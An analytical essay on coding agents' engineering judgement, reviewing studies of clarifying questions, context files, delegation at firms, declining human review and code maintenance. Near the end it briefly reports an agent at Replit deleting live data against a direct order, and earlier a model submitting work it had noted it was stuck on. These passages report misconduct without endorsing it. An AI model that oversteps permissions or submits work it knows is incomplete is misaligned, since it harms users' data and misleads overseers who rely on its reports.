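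Each model had a stable style of play. At the lowest stakes, GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45 per cent of hands, while the three most cautious models played between 18 and 23 per cent. Most models became more careful as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played nearly 5 percentage points fewer hands with each increase, GPT-5.4 mainly raised the bet less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

This is some evidence that most current models notice a change in risk and respond to it. It also suggests that two firms using different models could describe the same risk and get different responses. It is uncertain whether this applies to software, because the stakes in poker are given in chips before every hand, while a request for an appointments page may not mention the stakes at all.

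Rong and colleagues measured whether the models changed their play, but not whether the change was wise. Poker strategy usually calls for bolder play when the blinds are large compared with each player's chips, because waiting for a good hand uses up chips quickly. The models that grew more cautious may therefore have reacted to the higher numbers without working out what those numbers meant for the game. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by adding a standby database whenever a request sounds serious, and a test would catch this only if it included cases like the hospital canteen.

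## Is the shortfall missing information or missing judgement?

If an agent adds a standby database for a hospital canteen's menu page, it may have misjudged the risk, or it may have had no way of knowing that the page only showed menus. A team can supply missing information by writing it down, giving the agent access to its records or answering its questions. But if the agent has the facts and still chooses badly, the team needs a better model or has to make the decision itself.

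The two explanations overlap. An agent may lack a fact only because it didn't notice that it needed it, which is a failure of judgement. Somebody could have told the agent about the menus if it had asked.

### Where the facts are

The facts behind a tradeoff are in several places, and some are much easier for an agent to reach than others. Take the appointments page for the dialysis unit:

| Where the fact is | Example | How an agent could get it |
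|---|---|---|
| Code | The application already uses PostgreSQL | Read the repository |
| Written records | The unit's contract allows one hour of downtime a month | Search the documents, if it has access |
| Conversations | The team agreed last week to rent its next database | Read a transcript or notes |
| People's heads | The only operations engineer is about to resign | Ask |
| The future | A second hospital may adopt the page | Estimate the chance, and keep the design easy to change |

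Written records are less reliable than they look. Many teams now keep a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked such files against the code in 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2 per cent of their statements about where things are located were wrong. But the files often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, 33 were already false when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed false.

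They also leave out much of what a tradeoff depends on. The same paper cites a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74 per cent of the instructions to agents came without a reason. It also cites other research that found context files rarely explain how a system is likely to change.

Architectural decision records do give reasons, but about half of the repositories that use them contain only one to five, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*. *Lore* (2026) adds that the records routinely go out of date and omit the far more numerous smaller decisions, such as how a module retries a failed request. It proposes storing the reasons in the message that accompanies each code change, so that they stay with the change they explain.

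Conversations could fill some of the gaps. *GADR* (2026) describes an agent that writes decision records from meeting transcripts. Fifteen members of five student groups checked the results, and in 52 of 55 evaluations they agreed with the decision the agent extracted. In one of the exceptions, a group had discussed a Python script as a possibility, and the agent recorded it as decided. A coding agent that later read this record would treat an open question as settled.

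### Hints that contain the decision

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, the benchmark of deliberately vague requests, appears to test this directly. Each task also has a guided variant, which tells the agent substantially more about how to solve it without giving away the exact solution. With these hints, the number of tasks that no agent had solved fell from about 50 to about five. If both counts use the same standard, the hints let at least one agent solve roughly 45 tasks that none had solved without them.

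An agent that does better with a hint may have lacked more than information, because a hint can contain the decision as well as the facts. In the Harbor task, where the agent has to let a test run in several steps, one hint might be that many people already have single-step tests and won't rewrite them. The agent would still have to work out what this means for the design. If the hint were instead to list the steps in a configuration file, the agent would only have to write the code. Guidance about how to solve a task probably includes many hints of the second kind.

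The result also counts a task as solved if any agent solved it, so it doesn't show how often a typical agent succeeds with hints. Snorkel AI wrote the guided variants to check that its tasks were possible, and they do that well.

### Instruction files and recorded decisions

Controlled studies of context files have mostly found no gain in the share of tasks solved. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19 per cent. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23 per cent.

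The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But a description of the repository's layout didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner, presumably because they could already find them by searching.

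The files had little chance to help on these tasks. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each one as a precise specification of the expected behaviour. The rewriting made the tests fair, but it also supplied most of the information that a good context file might have added. The tests also couldn't measure whether an agent chose a design that suited the team. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise detected no gain in three Python repositories, though it could rule out only improvements larger than about 10 to 15 points.

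Records help much more when the agent needs something that isn't in the code. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) built a small analytics application and invented 15 decisions that its team had supposedly made. In one of eight tasks, Claude Code had to add a data export button. The company's security audit required every export to go through a logging function. The repository contained the function but no mention of this requirement, and the agent didn't use the function.

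The agent earned 46 per cent of the points for following the team's decisions when it had only the code, and 95 per cent when it also had access to the recorded decisions. The total cost rose by 28 per cent, from $4.13 to $5.28. A reviewer who didn't know which setup had produced each change would have merged all eight changes made with the recorded decisions, but only two of those made without them.

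Dillon and Varanasi work for Brief, which sells the system that supplied the records. Besides having the records, the agent with Brief wrote a specification before coding, could consult the system while it worked, and had 30 minutes per task instead of five. Some of the improvement may come from the planning.

Missing information doesn't explain all of the original failures either. According to the abstract, the agent followed every decision visible in the code, but in the detailed results it followed five of eight such decisions every time, one only half the time, and two never. For example, it ignored the project's existing database library. In another task, it found some helper functions for splitting a long list into pages, concluded that somebody had already done the work, and wrote nothing.

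More importantly, Brief's records told the agent what the team had decided. Like the written rules in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, they help with decisions that people have already made. When a tradeoff is new, the agent has no record to retrieve, and Naur's compiler story illustrates that good documents don't guarantee a good design.

### Do agents notice what they haven't been told?

When the answer isn't recorded anywhere, an agent has to realise that it needs the answer and ask for it. Older models seldom did. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 well-described software issues and had a model summarise each one, leaving out details such as error messages. The agent could ask questions of another model that had the full description.

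The agents almost never asked questions without explicit encouragement. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44 per cent of the vague issues. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that fell to 18 per cent, and it asked unnecessary questions on only 3 per cent of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at programming, never asked questions under any of the instructions.

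The answers helped. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, including some that the code could have answered, and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

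Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to see. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task, or added contradictions, so that many of the problems appeared only once the agent had started work. A simulated colleague answered any question that concerned one of the gaps. These are the results for the 150 software tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

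| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the steep fall in the success rates follows from the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it finds each of four gaps 36 per cent of the time, it will find all four in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts. Even at 80 per cent per gap, it would find all four only 41 per cent of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, though the agents' share of about a third is still poor.

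When they failed, OpenAI's models tended to proceed confidently on a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 more often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted the work anyway.

It seems that models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. Without that additional reward, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25 per cent chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software. This supports the view that agents can learn at least one part of an engineer's judgement.

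Newer models do better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client unlimited questions before coding. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest model's did so on 39 per cent.

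Even so, the agents stopped asking too early. On average, they got complete answers about only 34 to 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Astra's software still met 88.5 per cent of the individual requirements, so the agents worked out many requirements without complete answers, using the files they had, partial answers or guesses. They had much less trouble understanding the answers. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly only 3 to 6 per cent of the time.

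The timing of questions matters too. When Li and colleagues let two of the cheaper models keep asking questions while they coded, their success rates fell from 49 to 26 per cent and from 39 to 13 per cent. One possible reason is that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Agents can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a database query, it found 61 per cent of the gaps if it could inspect the database first, but only 11 per cent if it couldn't. Agents seem to do best when they explore first, then ask, then build.

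These experiments mostly test whether agents find out what the client wants. The missing detail is usually a definition, such as which schools count as "overcrowded", with one correct answer that the agent can apply directly. If the missing detail were the budget or staffing, the agent would still have to decide what to do after learning it.

### One question about traffic

A question about a tradeoff is worth asking only if the answer could change the design. Suppose a small company wants a job queue. Its figures are the same as the startup's in the original cost model, except that moving to another design later would take 120 engineer-days instead of 30. The request doesn't mention growth, and the agent estimates a 20 per cent chance that the company will outgrow a database table within a year. The table would then take an expected 35 engineer-days and the broker 43.4, so the agent should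 choose the table.

Now suppose the agent first asks, "Do you expect much more traffic this year?" There is an 80 per cent chance that the company expects nothing unusual, and a 20 per cent chance that it is about to sign a customer ten times the size of any other.

| Answer | Chance of outgrowing the table | Table | Broker | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual (80% likely) | 2.5% | 14 | 43.4 | Table |
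| A huge new customer (20% likely) | 90% | 119 | 43.4 | Broker |

If the company is about to sign the customer, the answer changes the design and saves 75.6 days. The value of the question is therefore:

chance that the answer changes the choice × days saved = 0.2 × 75.6 = about 15 days

The question takes a minute to answer, so an agent that doesn't ask it has made a serious mistake, even though the table was the right choice given what it knew.

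The same question would be useless at the original startup, where moving takes only 30 days and the table is better whatever the answer. If agents cut the work of building and migrating by 80 per cent, as one version of the model assumes, the question is worth only about an hour even at the company with the harder migration. To know whether to ask, an agent needs a rough idea of how hard the decision would be to reverse, so it has to use some judgement before it has the facts.

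Sometimes the company won't know the answer. The agent then has to use its earlier estimate of 20 per cent, which no document or question can improve until the company learns more.

### When the model has everything it needs

Experiments that give a model all the relevant information can separate poor judgement from missing information. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on two basic design principles, cohesion and coupling. Cohesion is how closely the parts of one module belong together, and coupling is how much separate modules depend on each other. Engineers usually want high cohesion and low coupling so that they can change one module without disturbing the rest.

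The researchers deliberately damaged the design of Java projects. To weaken cohesion, they moved unrelated functions into a class, which is a unit of Java code. To tighten coupling, they made one class create a specific version of another instead of accepting any suitable one. They then gave models the code and one of three tasks, each with less guidance than the last: confirm or reject a stated relationship, find everything related to a given item, or find all the relationships unaided.

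The scores below are F1 scores for coupling. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Confirm or reject | Find from one example | Find unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The models recognised tight coupling when somebody pointed to it, but often missed it when they had to find it themselves. Unrelated code made this worse. As the share of distracting classes rose from 10 to 90 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 70B's unaided score fell from 0.59 to 0.27. With 90 per cent distracting classes, its written reasoning mentioned only about 61 per cent of the classes, so it had apparently skipped many of them. Distracting code affected the models' judgements of cohesion less. It made little difference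 when they had guidance, but without it they became considerably worse at sorting a class's functions into the right groups.

Some of the decline reflects the difficulty of the task. Seven experienced developers and researchers answered a sample of the same questions, and their unaided score for coupling fell from 0.78 with little distracting code to 0.48 with a lot. The best model scored 0.38 in the hardest condition. The gap was larger for cohesion, which was scored on a different scale, with 0.70 for the human participants and 0.42 for the best model. Each condition had at most seven questions, so these comparisons are rough.

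All five models were small or inexpensive ones from 2025, and none was among the strongest even then. They also answered a single prompt, whereas a coding agent could run a program that lists the dependencies between classes. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. But some later evidence is consistent with these scores. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an experiment in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and detailed prompts didn't prevent it. In another experiment it cites, an architecture document helped a model keep to the intended design.

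### How much each explanation accounts for

Li and colleagues' experiment with Upwork jobs gives the best available estimate of how much missing information matters. They ran two of their cheapest models on the same 100 tasks under three conditions.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Could ask questions first | 49% | 39% |
| Had all the requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

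GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 tasks without any contact and 25 when it was given all the requirements. Missing information therefore accounted for about 73 per cent of its failures, and for 69 per cent of GLM-5.3 Flash's. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the tests required particular inputs and outputs that an agent could hardly guess.

When the agents could ask questions, giving them the full requirements would have removed about half of the remaining failures for both models. Because of sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The share might also be different for the stronger models, which Li and colleagues didn't test with the full requirements.

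But the simulated client knew all the requirements and would have answered any number of questions. The agents lacked this information because they didn't ask for it, so an engineer could reasonably blame their judgement for that half as well. A manager can still fix the problem by writing a fuller request or by using an agent that asks better questions.

The other half is software that failed its tests even when the agent had every requirement. Most of these failures are probably programming mistakes rather than bad tradeoffs, so neither more information nor better design judgement would prevent them.

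Missing information explains less of the poor quality that maintainers complain about. For example, Senior SWE-Bench's quality gates reject working changes that are bloated or ignore practices the agent could see in the repository. The agents in SlopCodeBench wrote less tangled code when instructed to, without needing new facts.

No one yet knows how often agents weigh the facts badly, because these experiments didn't tell them about the team, budget and risk and then check which design they chose. To measure this, a researcher could give an agent the tennis club and dialysis unit tasks in two versions. In one, the request would describe the circumstances in full, so any wrong choice would come from weighing them badly. In the other, a colleague would reveal the circumstances only if the agent asked, so any additional errors would come from not finding them out.

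## What firms find when agents do the work

Engineers at firms decide every day which choices to hand to an agent and which to keep, though firms haven't run the tennis club experiment either. Anthropic has published the most detail about these decisions. Its figures probably show more delegation than most firms would find, because it studied its own staff, who get its newest models early, and it sells the agent they use.

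### What engineers hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of it. Respondents chose that range from a list. In the study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 0 to 20 per cent is the lowest of five answers to the same question about the following year, so an engineer who could delegate nothing would presumably have chosen the same answer as one who could delegate 19 per cent.

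The interviews bear more directly on judgement. Anthropic's staff handed over work that was self-contained, easy to check or too minor to need good code. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. One engineer had so much unwritten knowledge of the team's code that explaining it to Claude would have taken longer than doing the job. The problem there was missing information, but a security engineer described poor judgement, saying that one of Claude's proposals was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior.

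The tasks people keep for themselves are weak evidence of what agents can't do, though. One person admitted to using Claude less on the more exciting tasks, and many engineers enjoy design. The division of work was also changing, with design and planning growing from 1 to 10 per cent of Claude Code use in six months. The best models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old.

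Later figures show engineers delegating far more of the coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May. This measures output and doesn't show who chose the design, which an engineer may have settled before Claude began. Anthropic also says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, but that people no longer need to supply the method for an underspecified problem, only the goal. Its evidence is that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May, 50 points more than six months earlier. But another Claude model judged success, mainly by whether the agent had clearly done the task without needing correction. A startup engineer who asked for a job queue and got a working message broker might not have corrected anything, even if a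 simpler design would have been better.

Anthropic came closer to measuring judgement with 129 research sessions in which a person had made a bad choice. It showed models the work before that choice and asked what they would do next. A judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. These results are useful for comparing the models with each other but not with people, since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, and the sessions were about research problems, not software design.

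None of the later figures comes from repeating the question about full delegation. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but an agent can lead work that a person still checks. Hiring may be a better guide to what the company thinks it still needs from people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and the ability to implement a design.

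Surveys of other firms' staff provide less evidence about design. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, not all of them engineers. About 33 per cent thought AI could handle 30 to 60 per cent of their tasks, 14 per cent thought it could handle 60 to 90 per cent, and 4 per cent thought it could do their whole job. The headline overstates these results, since about half put the share at 30 per cent or more and only 18 per cent put it clearly above half. METR (2026) also warned, when it published its own survey in May, that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), also a vendor's study, draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, which is evidence about jobs rather than design quality.

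### A company that doubled its pull requests

Records of what developers did are more reliable than their estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

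Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers adopted a tool and kept growing as they used it more. By April 2026, the gain was about 46 per cent on the most cautious estimate. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so this comparison can't show how much of it, if any, came from AI.

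The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, each developer used about $856 of Claude Code a month, or roughly $19 per pull request.

This study measured output, but one result may bear on judgement. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the rise could be due to chance. Older code tends to depend more on the unwritten knowledge that Naur described, and agents may be less useful without it. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference too, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

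The larger change was in who reviewed the code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
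| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number merged without any human review rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of all pull requests. They can catch bugs that are visible in the code, but are less likely to have information from outside it, such as the operations engineer's plan to leave in March. Human review used to be one of the last chances for somebody to mention this kind of information.

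*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for those that showed signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may reflect who submitted the work. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, but theirs was only about 50 per cent before agents were available.

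Anthropic's employees are also short of attention. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. A firm can reduce these delays by letting agents make more decisions on their own, whether or not the agents' judgment has improved.

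### Why a low revert rate can hide a bad design

Even with much less human review, pull requests that reverted an earlier change made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers each submitted about 1.4 times as many reverts, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

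These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and maintainability problems. A team's revert share can also fall when it has more mistakes to undo. If it goes from two reverts in 100 pull requests to three in 200, the share falls from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

Reverting is also the wrong remedy for most bad designs. Developers usually revert a change because something breaks soon after they merge it. If an agent built the payments firm's queue on a database table instead of a broker, the queue might work well for eight months. The firm would then outgrow it and record the migration as a new project. At the startup, an unnecessary broker might waste engineers' time for years without leading to a revert.

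The most important decisions may produce the fewest reverts because they are the hardest to undo. Once ten other changes depend on a database schema, a team can't undo it by reverting one pull request. A team with an agent may also find it quicker to patch a poor change than to revert it.

Anthropic looked at deletions as well as reverts, which is a slightly better test because teams eventually delete designs they replace. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Wilmers and colleagues' report, says the company compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Agent-written and human-written code was deleted and reverted at similar rates. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a bad design can survive for years before anyone has time to delete it.

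### More code than releases

A pull request has to go through several more stages before it becomes part of a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured some of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The figures show activity after adopting code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone, compared with using none of them.

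| Measure | Activity after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model treats code and human effort as poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For one stage of production, if code and human effort have equal weight, this means:

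output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and only code rises, to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why much faster coding may hardly affect how often a team ships.

The gap could have other causes. Suppose a team used to make 100 commits and ten releases a year, and now makes 280 commits and 13 releases. Each release contains about twice as many commits, so each may give users more. Some of the extra commits may repair earlier ones. Others may belong to prototypes that nobody meant to release, as at Anthropic, where staff said in 2025 that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work. The team may also have reviewed the agent's work and sensibly decided not to ship some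 of it.

The study counts commits and releases, so it is evidence about output. These counts can't identify repairs that might reflect poor design by agents, or refusals to ship that might reflect good judgement by people. The study also can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

Its data on app stores come closer to measuring whether the software was worth building, which no benchmark in this field does. The number of new apps rose on the Apple and Google stores and on the Chrome Web Store, but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share never attracted even a modest audience. Developers may be building things that nobody wants because trying an idea has become so easy. But good apps also take time to gain users, and Demirer and colleagues can't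 tell which explanation is right. In either case, a person probably still chose what to build.

### Are developers faster?

The best-known evidence against AI coding tools is a 2025 trial by METR. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it ran from February to June, before most developers had started to use agents heavily.

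From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, while the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both results could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

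METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so the study missed tasks that would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

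Both trials measured time, so they provide almost no evidence about engineering tradeoffs. A developer who accepts the first workable design finishes sooner than one who stops to ask whether it will handle next year's traffic. Some participants said that the quality of their work, or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, and measuring hours doesn't capture those differences.

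### When somebody else has to change the code

A design that suits its circumstances should be easier for the next person to work with, so studies of later maintenance are better evidence about judgement than studies of speed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful maintenance study, with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers.

In the first phase of the experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The median time was about 31 per cent lower for those who used AI. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each solution to a new developer, who had to extend it without AI. The new developers took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. So working faster with AI doesn't seem to have made the code harder for the next developer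 to extend.

The study measures code quality with CodeHealth, a metric from Borg's employer, CodeScene, but the result for completion time doesn't depend on that metric. A more serious limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat, so the developers were probably still making the design decisions themselves. The study shows that developers could use AI without making the code harder for colleagues to work on, at least on one feature of one application, but it didn't test agents that also choose the code's structure.

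*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found worse results over a longer period. The study compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added code much faster at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity rose by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

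Most of that extra complexity came from having more code. After allowing for the size and activity of each project, He and colleagues estimate that Cursor itself raised complexity by about 9 per cent. They found that complexity slowed later work, but it would have had to rise by about 300 per cent to cancel the gain in speed. They suspect instead that many developers lost enthusiasm for Cursor and stopped using it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person losing interest could have had a large effect.

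The Cursor study measured how complex whole projects became over several months, while *Echoes of AI* measured how long a person needed to make one change. Complexity is a doubtful measure of how long a change takes, as SlopCodeBench's results also suggest, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. In their 2026 paper on the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues cite recent work in which AI-generated code introduced technical debt and agent-written code had higher churn, meaning that more of it changed after it was written. High churn is a weaker sign of a poor first version than it used to be, because rewriting code now takes less effort.

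Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on whether other engineers can easily build on Claude's code. According to Anthropic, many of them thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. These are the opinions of people who work for the company that sells Claude, but who also have to maintain the code.

### Was it a bad tradeoff or a bug?

Production failures might seem to be the clearest evidence of bad judgement, but many come from ordinary bugs. Anthropic estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those faults were visible in the changes themselves, so finding them didn't require anyone to weigh one design against another. (Anthropic credits its engineers with writing that code, so the estimate isn't evidence about agents' designs.)

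The Bun rewrite's crash on a stray byte was also an ordinary bug, this time in agent-written code. The agents hadn't traded reliability for something else, because crashing served no other aim. The tradeoff in the project was Sumner's decision to replace the whole program at once and repair whatever broke, instead of moving it over piece by piece.

The Replit agent's deletion of live data is harder to classify because the immediate cause was that the agent ignored a direct order, not that it made a tradeoff. A better sense of architecture wouldn't have prevented that.

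But the agent could do this only because it had permission to delete live data, and whether to grant that permission is an engineering tradeoff. Direct access is quick to set up and lets the agent test its work on real records. A separate copy of the database takes time to create and keep up to date, but it limits the damage from a mistake. Direct access is reasonable for a prototype with no users. But if the records would take 60 engineer-days to rebuild and the copy would take two to set up and maintain, the copy is worth having once the chance of losing the records exceeds about 3 per cent. Whoever grants the access has to estimate that chance before the agent starts work.
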